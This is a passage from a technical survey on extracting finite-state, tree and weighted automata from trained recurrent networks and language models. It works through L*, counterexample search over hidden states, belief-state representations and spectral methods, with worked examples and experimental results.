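Most grouping methods have to decide how finely to divide the hidden space before it is clear which differences between vectors matter. Another approach uses the network's outputs to decide when to add a state. Two prefixes need different states only if there is some continuation that, when added to both, makes the network accept one string and reject the other. An algorithm can therefore search for such continuations and add a state only when it finds one.

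The standard algorithm of this kind, L\*, comes from Dana Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It learns an unknown regular language from a "teacher" that answers membership queries (is a given string in the language?) and equivalence queries (is a proposed automaton correct?). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

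### A run of L\*

Take the language of binary strings that do not contain 000, which is Tomita's fourth language with 0s and 1s in place of a's and b's. L\* keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. An entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language, and 0 otherwise. At the start, the empty string is the only prefix and the only suffix. The table also needs a row for each one-symbol extension of a prefix, because these rows determine the transitions:

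| Prefix | Followed by nothing |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

The three rows are the same, so the table does not yet distinguish the prefixes. L\* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every string, and the teacher returns the counterexample 000.

L\* now adds suffixes of the counterexample as columns, here 0 and 00. (The whole string 000 is also a suffix, but its column would contain 0 in every row.) The row for the prefix 0 becomes 1, 1, 0, which differs from the row for the empty prefix, so 0 becomes a new state and its extensions 00 and 01 join the table. The row for 00 is new too, and then the row for 000. After that, every extension has the same row as some existing state. Such a table is called closed:

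| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | C |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D |

The transitions follow from the table. For example, the prefix 001 has the row of state A, so a 1 leads from C to A. The resulting automaton is the minimal one, and the teacher accepts it. The whole run takes membership queries on 19 different strings and two equivalence queries.

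The table tests whether prefixes are equivalent using a finite set of suffixes. If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix separates them, so they are not equivalent. The table therefore never has more distinct rows than the minimal automaton has states. Each counterexample adds at least one distinct row, so learning a minimal automaton with $n$ states takes at most $n$ equivalence queries. But a new suffix may later separate two prefixes that currently have the same row. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), which extends L\*, therefore describes the states as one representative for each class that the current suffixes can separate.

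In Angluin's original version, the prefixes of a counterexample become rows. Two of these prefixes can then have identical rows while their extensions by the same symbol have different rows. Wickramasinghe and colleagues call a table without such pairs consistent. L\* restores consistency by adding a suffix that separates the two prefixes.

### Using the network as the teacher

Running a trained network on a string immediately answers a membership query, but the network cannot answer an equivalence query. It may have far too many states for Rabin and Scott's bound on the length of a counterexample to help. Marzouk also points out that even a network that generalises well on a regular language may not itself accept a regular language. In that case every automaton L\* proposes is wrong, so with a perfect teacher the algorithm never stops.

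One substitute is to try random strings until the network and the automaton disagree, which can come with a statistical guarantee. This works badly when strings that reveal a disagreement are rare. Suppose the network recognises balanced brackets mixed with letters, using an alphabet of 28 symbols, and L\* has proposed an automaton that tracks the brackets only to depth 1. Of the 614,656 four-symbol strings, only (()) is balanced and has depth 2.

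Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, search for counterexamples with the help of the hidden states. They divide the hidden space into cells, starting with a single cell that covers all of it. When L\* proposes an automaton, they proceed as follows:

1. Explore the cells as Omlin and Giles do, following only the first vector that reaches each cell. Let the proposed automaton read the same symbols, and pair each cell with the automaton state reached at the same time.
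2. If the network and the automaton disagree about any string read on the way, return that string to L\* as a counterexample.
3. If two prefixes $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same cell but to different automaton states, find a suffix $s$ that separates the two states. One must exist, because L\* always proposes a minimal automaton. Ask the network about $w_1s$ and $w_2s$.
4. If the automaton is wrong about either string, return that string as a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network treats the two prefixes differently and the cell is too coarse, so split the cell and explore again.
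5. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, accept the automaton.

The pairing in the first step is an attempt to build the map $m$ in the definition of a state match. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, state the same three conditions, but they map cells rather than individual hidden states, which affects what the procedure can guarantee.

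Suppose a network has learned the "no 000" language perfectly, L\* has proposed the four-state automaton, and there is still only one cell. The start vector pairs this cell with state A. Reading a 0 leads back to the same cell but takes the automaton to state B, which creates a conflict. The suffix 00 separates A from B, so the network has to classify 00 and 000. It accepts 00 and rejects 000, as the automaton does, so the automaton is right and the cell has to be split.

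The split uses a support-vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest vectors on either side. Weiss and colleagues use a version that allows curved boundaries. Each split adds only one cell, however many components the hidden vector has, whereas the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of components. A split does not have to be perfect, because vectors left in the wrong cell can cause another conflict later.

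Starting with one cell can make the exploration stop too soon. If L\* proposes the one-state automaton for the same network, the exploration reads a 0 and a 1, returns each time to the same cell and state, and finishes without a conflict or ever reading 000. Weiss and colleagues take two precautions. They supply one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and check both at every equivalence query. For this language, the shortest rejected string is 000. They also make the first split much finer than the later ones by cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which gives up to 1,024 cells.

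In the 2022 version, Weiss and colleagues also tested the procedure with the first split reduced to one dimension and without the extra random strings they otherwise checked before accepting an automaton. In most settings, the procedure then accepted L\*'s first proposal in the majority of runs, and accuracy fell sharply.

### Small languages and nested brackets

Weiss and colleagues recovered every automaton in under two seconds from GRUs trained on the seven Tomita languages. When they repeated the experiment for the 2022 version, L\* using only random strings to find counterexamples also recovered all seven, in about ten seconds each, so their success on these languages is only weak evidence for the value of their own counterexample search.

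Larger random languages separate the methods better. The 2022 experiments used 30 random automata and trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on each. Extraction had a limit of 30 seconds, after which the procedure returned L\*'s last proposal. These are the averages for LSTMs on ten languages with three symbols and ten states:

| Units per layer | Network's test accuracy | States in the L\* automaton | Agreement with the network at length 1,000: L\* | Agreement with the network at length 1,000: k-means |
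|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 88% | 67% |
| 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 99% | 74% |
| 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 89% |

The k-means results come from the best of seven automata, with up to 31 clusters. Because the vectors for one automaton state often form several separate clusters, 31 were probably too few for ten states, and more might have narrowed the gap. On GRUs, k-means did nearly as well as L\* for the simpler languages. Weiss and colleagues do not explain the difference between the architectures, but it fits Muškardin and colleagues' finding that GRUs form the cleanest clusters.

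A grid with two intervals per dimension was impractical on the same networks. For the LSTMs with 500 units, it produced about 65,000 states in 500 seconds, and the unfinished automata could not process any of the sampled strings of 50 symbols or more.

Balanced brackets show the advantage of searching through the hidden states most clearly. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on nearly 45,000 strings each, with brackets nested up to 11 deep among the letters a to z, until both networks classified every training string correctly. They then ran L\* on each network for 400 seconds, once with their own search and once with random strings:

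| Network | Depth reached: their search | Depth reached: random strings | Agreement on training strings: their search | Agreement on training strings: random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 8 | 2 | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| LSTM | 8 | 3 | 99.98% | 94.19% |

Most of the counterexamples from their search were as simple as possible: (()), then ((())), and so on, each adding one level to the automaton. For the LSTM, none took more than 14 seconds to find. The random search needed 58 seconds to find tg(gu()uh) and almost four minutes for the next one. Short counterexamples also help L\*, because long ones often made the automaton much larger without improving it on other strings.

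No finite automaton recognises balanced brackets of unlimited depth, so this process would never end for a perfect network. But these networks made mistakes. The GRU accepted an unbalanced string, which became its second-to-last counterexample, and the next automaton no longer described balanced brackets to any fixed depth.

### Networks that are almost right

The same search exposed mistakes in an LSTM that had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Weiss and colleagues had trained it to recognise simple email addresses ending in .com, .net, or .co followed by a two-letter country code. Within seconds, their method found that the LSTM also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and "5x.nem". In 400 seconds, a random search found no counterexample other than the valid address it started with.

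The intended language needs only 13 states. After 178 seconds, L\* had built an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L\* did not finish the next revision in time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe this network.

L\* created each of the 134 states only because the network's outputs distinguished it from all the others, so any automaton that agrees with this LSTM on every string must have at least that many. Grid and clustering methods don't guarantee that every state is needed, since a badly placed boundary can create states that correspond to nothing in the network's behaviour.

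A small flaw in the network can still produce a large automaton. Suppose a network recognises the "no 000" language correctly except that it also accepts the single string 1110001. The minimal automaton must now track whether the input so far is a prefix of that string. Each of the string's eight prefixes, including the empty one and the whole string, needs its own state, so the automaton grows from 4 states to 12. L\* cannot treat the extra string as noise, and a network with many scattered errors can make the automaton grow until the algorithm runs out of time.

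In the LSTM results, less accurate networks also produced larger automata. When Weiss and colleagues raised L\*'s time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds on a set of imperfect networks, agreement improved only slightly. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but with the longest limit, at least one revision of the automaton in every extraction took 314 seconds or more. The bottleneck for these networks was filling in L\*'s observation table.

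A large automaton can describe a network accurately even if it is hard to read. Another LSTM learned to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them, and it also reached 100% training and test accuracy. L\* proposed the intended seven-state automaton after 9.5 seconds. Another 85 seconds of searching showed that the network also accepted "aca11", which lacks the digits 2 to 5. After 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states and matched the network on all the training strings and on at least 99.9% of random strings at every length tested.

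Weiss and colleagues note that an automaton the procedure accepts may still differ from the network. The exploration follows only one vector from each cell, and another vector in the same cell may behave differently. In one of their LSTM experiments, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language, and the automaton and the network often disagreed. The procedure would also miss the slow drift in the one-unit LSTM, because once the cells separate Even from Odd, the exploration would not go on to read a very long run of 0s.

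### Newer query methods

Wickramasinghe and colleagues keep the overall design but replace the support-vector machine with the flat boundary described earlier. They check strings in order of length, up to the training length, instead of exploring each cell once. Their automata agreed with 25 of 27 LSTMs on every string of length up to 15, or up to 10 for languages with a three-symbol alphabet. For the LSTM trained on the "no 000" language, they recovered the four-state automaton.

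One failure was on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. Its minimal automaton has 32 states because it must track the last five symbols. When the ten-second limit ran out, the method's automaton had 28 states and agreed with the LSTM on 68% of strings, although the LSTM was 99% accurate. The other failure involved an LSTM that had hardly learned its language.

The result that Wickramasinghe and colleagues got for Tomita 5 shows why an automaton shouldn't be judged by its size. The language needs four states, and they extracted a four-state automaton that agreed with the LSTM on every string tested. But half the strings that the LSTM accepted were not in the language, and the automaton reproduced those errors. The extraction was still correct, because its purpose was to describe what the network had learned.

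All versions of L\* take more work as the alphabet grows, because every state needs one extra row per symbol. The email network required 38 rows for each state. The real-valued inputs that Slimi and colleagues consider would require infinitely many rows. Their method avoids this problem by using only recorded runs, but when it is unclear whether two states should be merged, it cannot query the network with a string that would resolve the doubt.

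L\* can also query a language model if someone first turns its probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Weiss and colleagues did this for an LSTM trained to generate $a^n b^n$. They counted a string as accepted if the model gave every symbol, and then the end of the string, a probability of at least 0.1. The automata covered $n$ up to 20 before the 400-second limit. (A weighted version of L\*, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) describe in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, uses the probabilities themselves.)

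### From finite automata to grammars

For brackets and $a^n b^n$, the series of proposed automata is more informative than the final automaton alone, because each automaton repeats the structure of the one before and adds a level. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, look for the rule behind such a series and convert it into a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that can nest phrases to any depth. They suggest using the grammar alongside the network, because the network becomes less accurate as brackets get deeper and farther apart.

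Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*, make nesting part of the input instead. They study visibly pushdown languages, in which every symbol is fixed in advance as opening, closing or neutral. Each string with matching brackets then corresponds to a tree. If $a$ opens and $b$ closes, the tree for $a\,w_1\,b\,w_2$ is

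$$\varphi(a\,w_1\,b\,w_2) = a\big(\varphi(w_1),\ b(\varphi(w_2))\big),$$

and the empty string becomes a leaf, □. The left branch under $a$ holds what is inside the brackets, and the right branch holds the closing bracket and whatever follows. The string $aabb$, for example, becomes $a(a(□, b(□)), b(□))$.

A tree automaton works from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state based on its symbol and its children's states. Two states are enough for balanced brackets of any depth, apart from a possible error state:

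- a leaf is "balanced";
- a $b$ above a "balanced" node is "closing";
- an $a$ with a "balanced" left branch and a "closing" right branch is "balanced".

An ordinary automaton needs ten states to reach depth 8, one for each depth from 0 to 8 and one for errors. L\* also works on trees, with subtrees replacing prefixes and trees with a gap replacing suffixes. Barbot and colleagues answer equivalence queries by combining random sampling with A\* search, which explores the most promising options first.

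Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021), who co-wrote the work, note in a comment on it that this class of languages excludes palindromes, because the same symbol would have to open in the first half and close in the second. Someone also has to decide beforehand which symbols open and close, although V-Star, a 2024 method for program inputs such as JSON and XML, infers the nesting structure automatically.

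Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, identify a more serious gap in Barbot and colleagues' algorithm. The algorithm rejects every tree that does not represent a properly matched string, without querying the network. It therefore cannot detect when a network accepts mismatched brackets, the kind of error that Weiss and colleagues found in their GRU.

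In work published in November 2026, da Silva and Yovine change the method to answer equivalence queries by sampling random trees, so they need only the model's yes-or-no answers and can study transformers as well as recurrent networks. They also let the algorithm query the model about mismatched strings. The algorithm still answers "no" without querying the model when a malformed tree spells a properly matched string, because the correct tree for that string already records the model's answer.

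On 15 languages that really are visibly pushdown, the change made no difference: the algorithm asked about mismatched strings 24,228 times, and the answer was always "no". The results were very different for a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets of one type:

| Algorithm | Membership queries | Queries about mismatched strings | Mismatched strings the transformer accepted | States |
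|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule for malformed trees | 136 | 78 | 33 | 2 |
| New rule | 13,594 | 12,001 | 9,535 | 53 |

In the first row, da Silva and Yovine recorded the transformer's answers about mismatched strings but did not pass them to the algorithm, so it returned the two-rule grammar for balanced brackets and gave no sign of a problem. The new version used those answers, and its tree automaton grew to 53 states. The grammars from both versions agreed on the properly matched strings in the sample.

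One accepted mismatched string is enough to show that the transformer's language is not visibly pushdown with these brackets. The transformer accepted 79% of the mismatched queries, but this is not an error rate because the algorithm chose most of those strings. The new version's grammar is also hard to read. It has 259 rules, most of them unreachable or duplicated, and da Silva and Yovine have no simple way to reduce it because visibly pushdown languages, unlike regular languages, do not generally have a unique minimal automaton.

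## Matching a language model's next-symbol probabilities

L\* requires yes-or-no answers, and reducing a language model's probabilities to such answers discards most of what the model has learned. With a cutoff of 0.1, a symbol with probability 0.11 counts the same as one with probability 0.9. A finite-state summary of a language model should preserve the probabilities.

Equivalence is then stricter, since two prefixes are equivalent only if every continuation has the same probability after both. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) groups the pasts of a random process in this way. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) extends the Myhill–Nerode relation to language models and uses it to define which models are regular. A finite automaton with probabilities can produce data whose prefixes fall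 into infinitely many equivalence classes, which cannot happen with yes-or-no answers.

### Automata with probabilities and weights

A probabilistic automaton (PDFA) is a DFA in which each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol, including a special symbol for the end of the string, in place of an accept or reject label. For example, the two-state automaton for an even number of 1s could have these probabilities:

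| State | 0 | 1 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Odd | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path. For the string 11, it is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.036.

A weighted automaton (WFA) is more general. It has a starting row vector $\alpha$, one square matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$, and a final column vector $\beta$, and it gives the string $\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_n$ the number

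$$f(\sigma_1\cdots\sigma_n) = \alpha A_{\sigma_1} A_{\sigma_2} \cdots A_{\sigma_n}\beta .$$

After each prefix, the machine holds a vector with one number per state, so it can be partly in several states at once. The numbers can be negative, and the results need not be probabilities. If $\alpha$ and every row of every matrix each have a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the machine is always in exactly one state, like a DFA.

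### Measuring the error

Let $p$ and $q$ be the network's and the automaton's distributions over the next symbol. The usual total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_\sigma |p(\sigma)-q(\sigma)|$. Weiss and colleagues use the same name for the largest difference on any single symbol. The two measures agree when there are two symbols, but they can differ greatly for larger alphabets. If $p$ is spread evenly over ten symbols and $q$ over ten others, the largest difference on any symbol is 0.1, but the usual distance is 1, its maximum.

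Two other measures look only at the order of the symbols. The word error rate is the fraction of positions at which the network and the automaton disagree about the most likely next symbol. The ranking score, called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), compares the automaton's $k$ top-ranked symbols $a_1,\dots,a_k$ with the network's own top $k$, $b_1,\dots,b_k$:

$$\text{NDCG}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(a_i)}{\log_2(i+1)} \Bigg/ \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(b_i)}{\log_2(i+1)} .$$

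A perfect ranking scores 1, but a bad one can score almost as high. If the network gives two symbols probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the automaton ranks them in the wrong order, the score is still 0.91.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole strings by averaging $\log(p(w)/q(w))$ over strings $w$ drawn from $p$, so small errors at each symbol add up along the string. Such distances can be hard to compute exactly, and most experiments estimate them from samples.

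### A two-state source with no exact finite summary

A hidden Markov model is a random source with a finite number of states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a state, both at random. Take a source with two states:

- State A always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with probability 1/2 each.
- State B emits 1 and stays in B with probability 1/2, or emits 0 and moves to A with probability 1/2.

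Marzen and Crutchfield call it the Simple Nonunifilar Source in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017). "Nonunifilar" means the current state and the emitted symbol do not always determine the next state. Here, a 1 emitted from A may lead to either state.

An observer who knows the source's rules but sees only its symbols can do no better than track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities form the belief state. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one state to another:

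$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\ 0 & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows and columns are in the order A, B. When the observer sees $x$, the belief $\eta$, written as a row vector, becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of 1s and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

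A 0 can only come from B and always leads to A, so after a 0 the observer is certain that the source is in A, and $\eta = (1, 0)$. Before the division, each further 1 halves the weight on A and gives B half the sum of both weights. After $n$ ones the weights are therefore $2^{-n}$ and $n2^{-n}$, and the belief in B is $n/(n+1)$. Since B emits a 0 half the time, the chance that the next symbol is 0 is

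$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)} .$$

| Ones since the last 0 | Belief in B | Chance of 0 next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 0.45 |
| 49 | 49/50 | 0.49 |

These values keep rising towards 1/2 and never repeat, so no two run lengths are equivalent. An exact probabilistic automaton would therefore need infinitely many states, even though a two-state machine produces the data.

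A simple approximate summary has one state for each run length from 0 to 48 and a fiftieth state for all longer runs. The true chance of a 0 in this last state lies between 0.49 and 0.5, so any value in that range is within 0.01 of it. If the last state uses 0.49, 25 states are enough, because the true chance lies between 0.48 and 0.5 from the 24th 1 onwards.

Even fewer states are enough if rare errors matter less. In the long run, only 1.1% of positions follow nine or more 1s in a row. An automaton with ten states is therefore exact at almost 99% of positions and wrong by less than 0.05 at the rest.

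The measures based on order fail here. Because 0 never becomes more likely than 1, a one-state automaton that always gives 0 a probability of 0.25 has a word error rate of 0 and a perfect ranking score, even though it captures none of the source's memory.

A weighted automaton can represent the source exactly with two states. Its matrices are $T^{(0)}$ and $T^{(1)}$, its final vector is $\mathbf{1}$, and its starting vector is (1/2, 1/2), the proportions of time that the source spends in A and B. It assigns the string 0110 a probability of 1/16. A recurrent network needs even less memory, because it can store a single continuous value $b$, the probability that the source is in B given the symbols so far. A 0 resets $b$ to 0, and a 1 changes it to $1/(2-b)$. A deterministic machine that stores only a state from a list needs infinitely many states to represent the source exactly.

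The set of possible beliefs is usually infinite even for sources with few hidden states, according to *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020). Marzen and Crutchfield work out how fast the number of states has to grow as the summary becomes more accurate. They divide the space of beliefs into small cubes and treat each occupied cube as a state. If $d$ is the amount of information about the future that the summary loses, the number of states grows no faster than about

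$$\left(\frac{1}{d}\right)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs. For three sources with three hidden states each, they estimate $D$ at about 0.3, 1.8 and 1.9. Reducing the loss tenfold would then multiply the bound by about 2 for the first source and by about 80 for the third. The two-state source above is easier still, because the loss shrinks roughly exponentially as states are added.

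### Belief states in trained networks

An ideal predictor of such a source must keep enough information to compute the belief state, but this requirement does not determine how a trained network stores that information. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues found that small transformers trained on data from hidden Markov models encode the belief state linearly. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the result to LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks.

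They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from three sources. The first, Mess3, is a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. No finite hidden Markov model can generate the sequences from the other two sources. The smallest machine for one of them uses the mathematics of a single quantum bit, and the other needs a further generalisation. The sequences and networks are still classical, and the machines are closely related to weighted automata. Each machine's state is a few numbers, which need not be probabilities.

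After each string of symbols, Riechers and colleagues joined the activations of all the network's layers into one vector. They fitted a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from these vectors to the correct belief vectors. They checked the geometry by comparing the angles between pairs of mapped vectors with the angles between the correct ones. For both LSTMs and transformers, $R^2$, the share of the variation explained, was between 0.99 and 1.00 on all three sources.

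Untrained networks gave a poor fit, so the result does not come merely from fitting a map to vectors with many components. The fit was also much worse for the beliefs of an approximation that remembers only the last three symbols, with $R^2$ between 0.36 and 0.88. In the quantum example, the map's error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 passes through the data, as the prediction error also fell.

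This is a good fit to an exact continuous description, but on Mess3 it shows little more than that the network predicts well. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that the beliefs for Mess3 are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so a linear probe cannot distinguish the two. They therefore designed sources whose beliefs contain more information than the next-symbol probabilities, and gave sequences from these sources to six existing language models without further training. Across these sources and Mess3, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

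Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations. Predictions stayed about as good when the interventions preserved the correct belief, but became much worse when an unrelated belief replaced it. This is evidence that the models use the information, which a probe alone cannot provide, although all six models are transformers rather than LSTMs.

Given these results, a lack of clusters among the hidden states may come from the source itself. If the source has infinitely many belief states, a network that predicts it well should have hidden states spread over a continuous or fractal set. A clustering algorithm used to extract an automaton will still return as many groups as the user requests, but no finite number is correct.

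### Networks that imitate a hidden Markov model

Generating such data is a different problem from predicting it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple recurrent networks with ReLU units to produce sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. The networks' only input was new random noise at every step, which they had to turn into random switches between outputs.

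The target models had two to five hidden states and three possible outputs, and the networks reproduced their statistics closely. Torre and colleagues found that without noise, every network settled at a single point, wherever it started. One might have expected a separate stable point for each hidden state, with noise occasionally moving the network between them.

With noise, the hidden vector moved round a closed loop. It lingered in slow regions, each associated with one output, and moved quickly between them. It left each slow region through what Torre and colleagues call a "kick-zone", where a small group of units, the "kick neurons", started the next fast transition. Other groups of units added up the noise until it was enough to set off the kick neurons. Torre and colleagues confirmed the role of the kick neurons by intervening on them.

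The slow regions do not correspond one-to-one to the hidden states. When Torre and colleagues lengthened the target from a chain of two hidden states to a chain of five, the networks formed no additional slow regions. They produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how the loop lined up with the output weights. Grouping the hidden vectors by slow region would therefore recover the main outputs but miss some of the source's states. When every state in the target could lead to every other, or when the states formed a ring, the networks combined several loops of the same kind.

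These networks don't contradict the belief-state results, because generating the next symbol is a different task from prediction, which requires estimating the probabilities of the hidden states that the observed symbols might have come from. These networks are also simple and driven by noise, so they don't show how an LSTM language model stores a prefix.

### L\* with a tolerance

Weiss and colleagues adapt L\* to extract a probabilistic automaton from any language model that outputs next-symbol probabilities. Each entry in the algorithm's table is the probability of the last symbol of a string given the symbols before it. They don't use the probabilities of whole strings because these become tiny for long strings, which would make all long prefixes look alike.

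A trained network's probabilities almost never agree exactly, so the algorithm treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance $t$. This makes it possible to find a small automaton, but "equal within $t$" is not an equivalence relation because it is not transitive. On the two-state source, for example, the probability of a 0 is 0.25 after one 1, 0.333 after two and 0.375 after three. With $t=0.1$, the first and second values count as equal, and so do the second and third, but the first and third do not.

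The algorithm therefore has to choose how to group the rows. It starts with a rough grouping and splits it until two conditions hold:

- all the rows in a group are within $t$ of one another;
- for each symbol, all the prefixes in a group lead to the same next group.

The second condition can force many more states than the first. On the two-state source, runs of one and two 1s could share a group by the first condition. But another 1 would keep the first prefix in that group and move the second out of it, so they have to separate. With $t=0.1$, the smallest grouping of all run lengths that meets both conditions has five states: one each for 0, 1, 2 and 3 ones, and one for all longer runs. (Carrasco and colleagues show that the two natural ways of defining a regular language model agree for relations that survive adding a symbol, as equivalence does, but not for relations in general.)

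Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries by sampling strings, up to 500 per query in their experiments, and looking for a prefix after which the network's and automaton's next-symbol distributions differ by more than $t$. If the algorithm stops early, the automaton still agrees with the network within the tolerance on every prefix in the table. For all other strings, the samples are the only evidence of agreement.

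They tested the method on two-layer LSTMs and compared it with three alternatives: spectral extraction of a weighted automaton; ALERGIA, an older algorithm that builds a probabilistic automaton from sampled strings by merging states; and an $n$-gram model, which predicts the next symbol from the last $n-1$ symbols, here with $n$ up to 6. Ten of the LSTMs learned data from SPiCe, a competition in predicting sequences, and three learned small automata that need to remember something from arbitrarily far back. These are the word error rates against the network for some of them:

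| Training data | Symbols | L\* (number of states) | Spectral | ALERGIA | $n$-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 0.093 (152) | 0.319 | 0.376 | 0.337 |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 0.080 (962) | 0.263 | 0.419 | 0.278 |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 0.301 (4,999) | 0.453 | 0.639 | 0.099 |
| SPiCe 9 | 11 | 0.503 (4,992) | 0.303 | 0.501 | 0.123 |
| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 0.442 (4,999) | 0.531 | 0.641 | 0.079 |
| Nine-state cycle | 2 | 0.000 (9) | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.129 |
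| Tomita 5 with probabilities | 2 | 0.000 (4) | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.189 |

L\* recovered the exact structure of all three small automata. ALERGIA's errors on these languages were low, but its automata had between 25 and 56 states instead of four to nine. An $n$-gram model cannot represent these languages at any $n$. On SPiCe, L\* had a lower error than spectral extraction for eight of the ten networks, but $n$-grams had the lowest error for six. The abstract of the conference version by Weiss and colleagues describes the results as "better or equal" to those of $n$-grams, which is not true for those six networks.

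In the experiments, the table could hold at most 5,000 prefixes. An automaton with 4,999 states has almost one state per prefix, which means the algorithm merged hardly any of them. Such an automaton is more like a list of prefixes than a summary of the network. The $n$-gram tables were much larger, with up to 186,601 entries, but they were built from five million sampled strings and could exploit the fact that nearby symbols often predict the next one well.

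The result also depends heavily on the tolerance. For SPiCe 1, a tolerance of 0.1 led L\* to accept an automaton with a single state and an error of 0.376. Halving the tolerance gave the 152-state automaton in the table. With 20 symbols, many probabilities are so small that quite different distributions can count as equal within the tolerance. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the algorithm stops too soon, but this does not identify a correct value.

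### Spectral learning and regression

Spectral learning avoids the problem of grouping states by looking for a weighted automaton instead. It begins with a table called a Hankel matrix, which has prefixes as rows, suffixes as columns, and the probability of the combined string in each entry. For the two-state source, taking the probability of a string to mean the chance that the source's output begins with it, a corner of the table looks like this:

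| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The third row equals the first minus the second. Every other row of the infinite table is also a combination of the first two, so the table has rank 2. The rank equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton, so two states are enough for this source.

A network's table is noisy and usually has a much higher rank. The method therefore uses singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into components ordered by importance, and keeps only the top $k$. From these it computes the starting vector, the final vector and one matrix per symbol. The result might not assign valid probabilities, even if the network does, so Weiss and colleagues did not compare the methods using measures that require probabilities.

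Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, combine this approach with a search guided by the network's hidden states. Their algorithm builds a weighted automaton from queries, then fits a regression function $p$ that should satisfy

$$p(\text{hidden state after } w) \approx \text{vector of the automaton after } w$$

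for as many prefixes $w$ as possible. This function plays the part of the map $m$ in a state match, except that it leads to a vector of weights instead of a single state. The affine map of Riechers and colleagues is of the same kind. The difference is that they knew the correct machine in advance, while Okudono and colleagues have to construct it.

Their algorithm uses $p$ to look for counterexamples. It first extends the prefixes that lead to little-explored parts of the automaton's space, and stops searching a region once it has examined enough prefixes there. If the network's output and the automaton's differ by 0.05 or more, the prefix is a counterexample and the algorithm expands the automaton.

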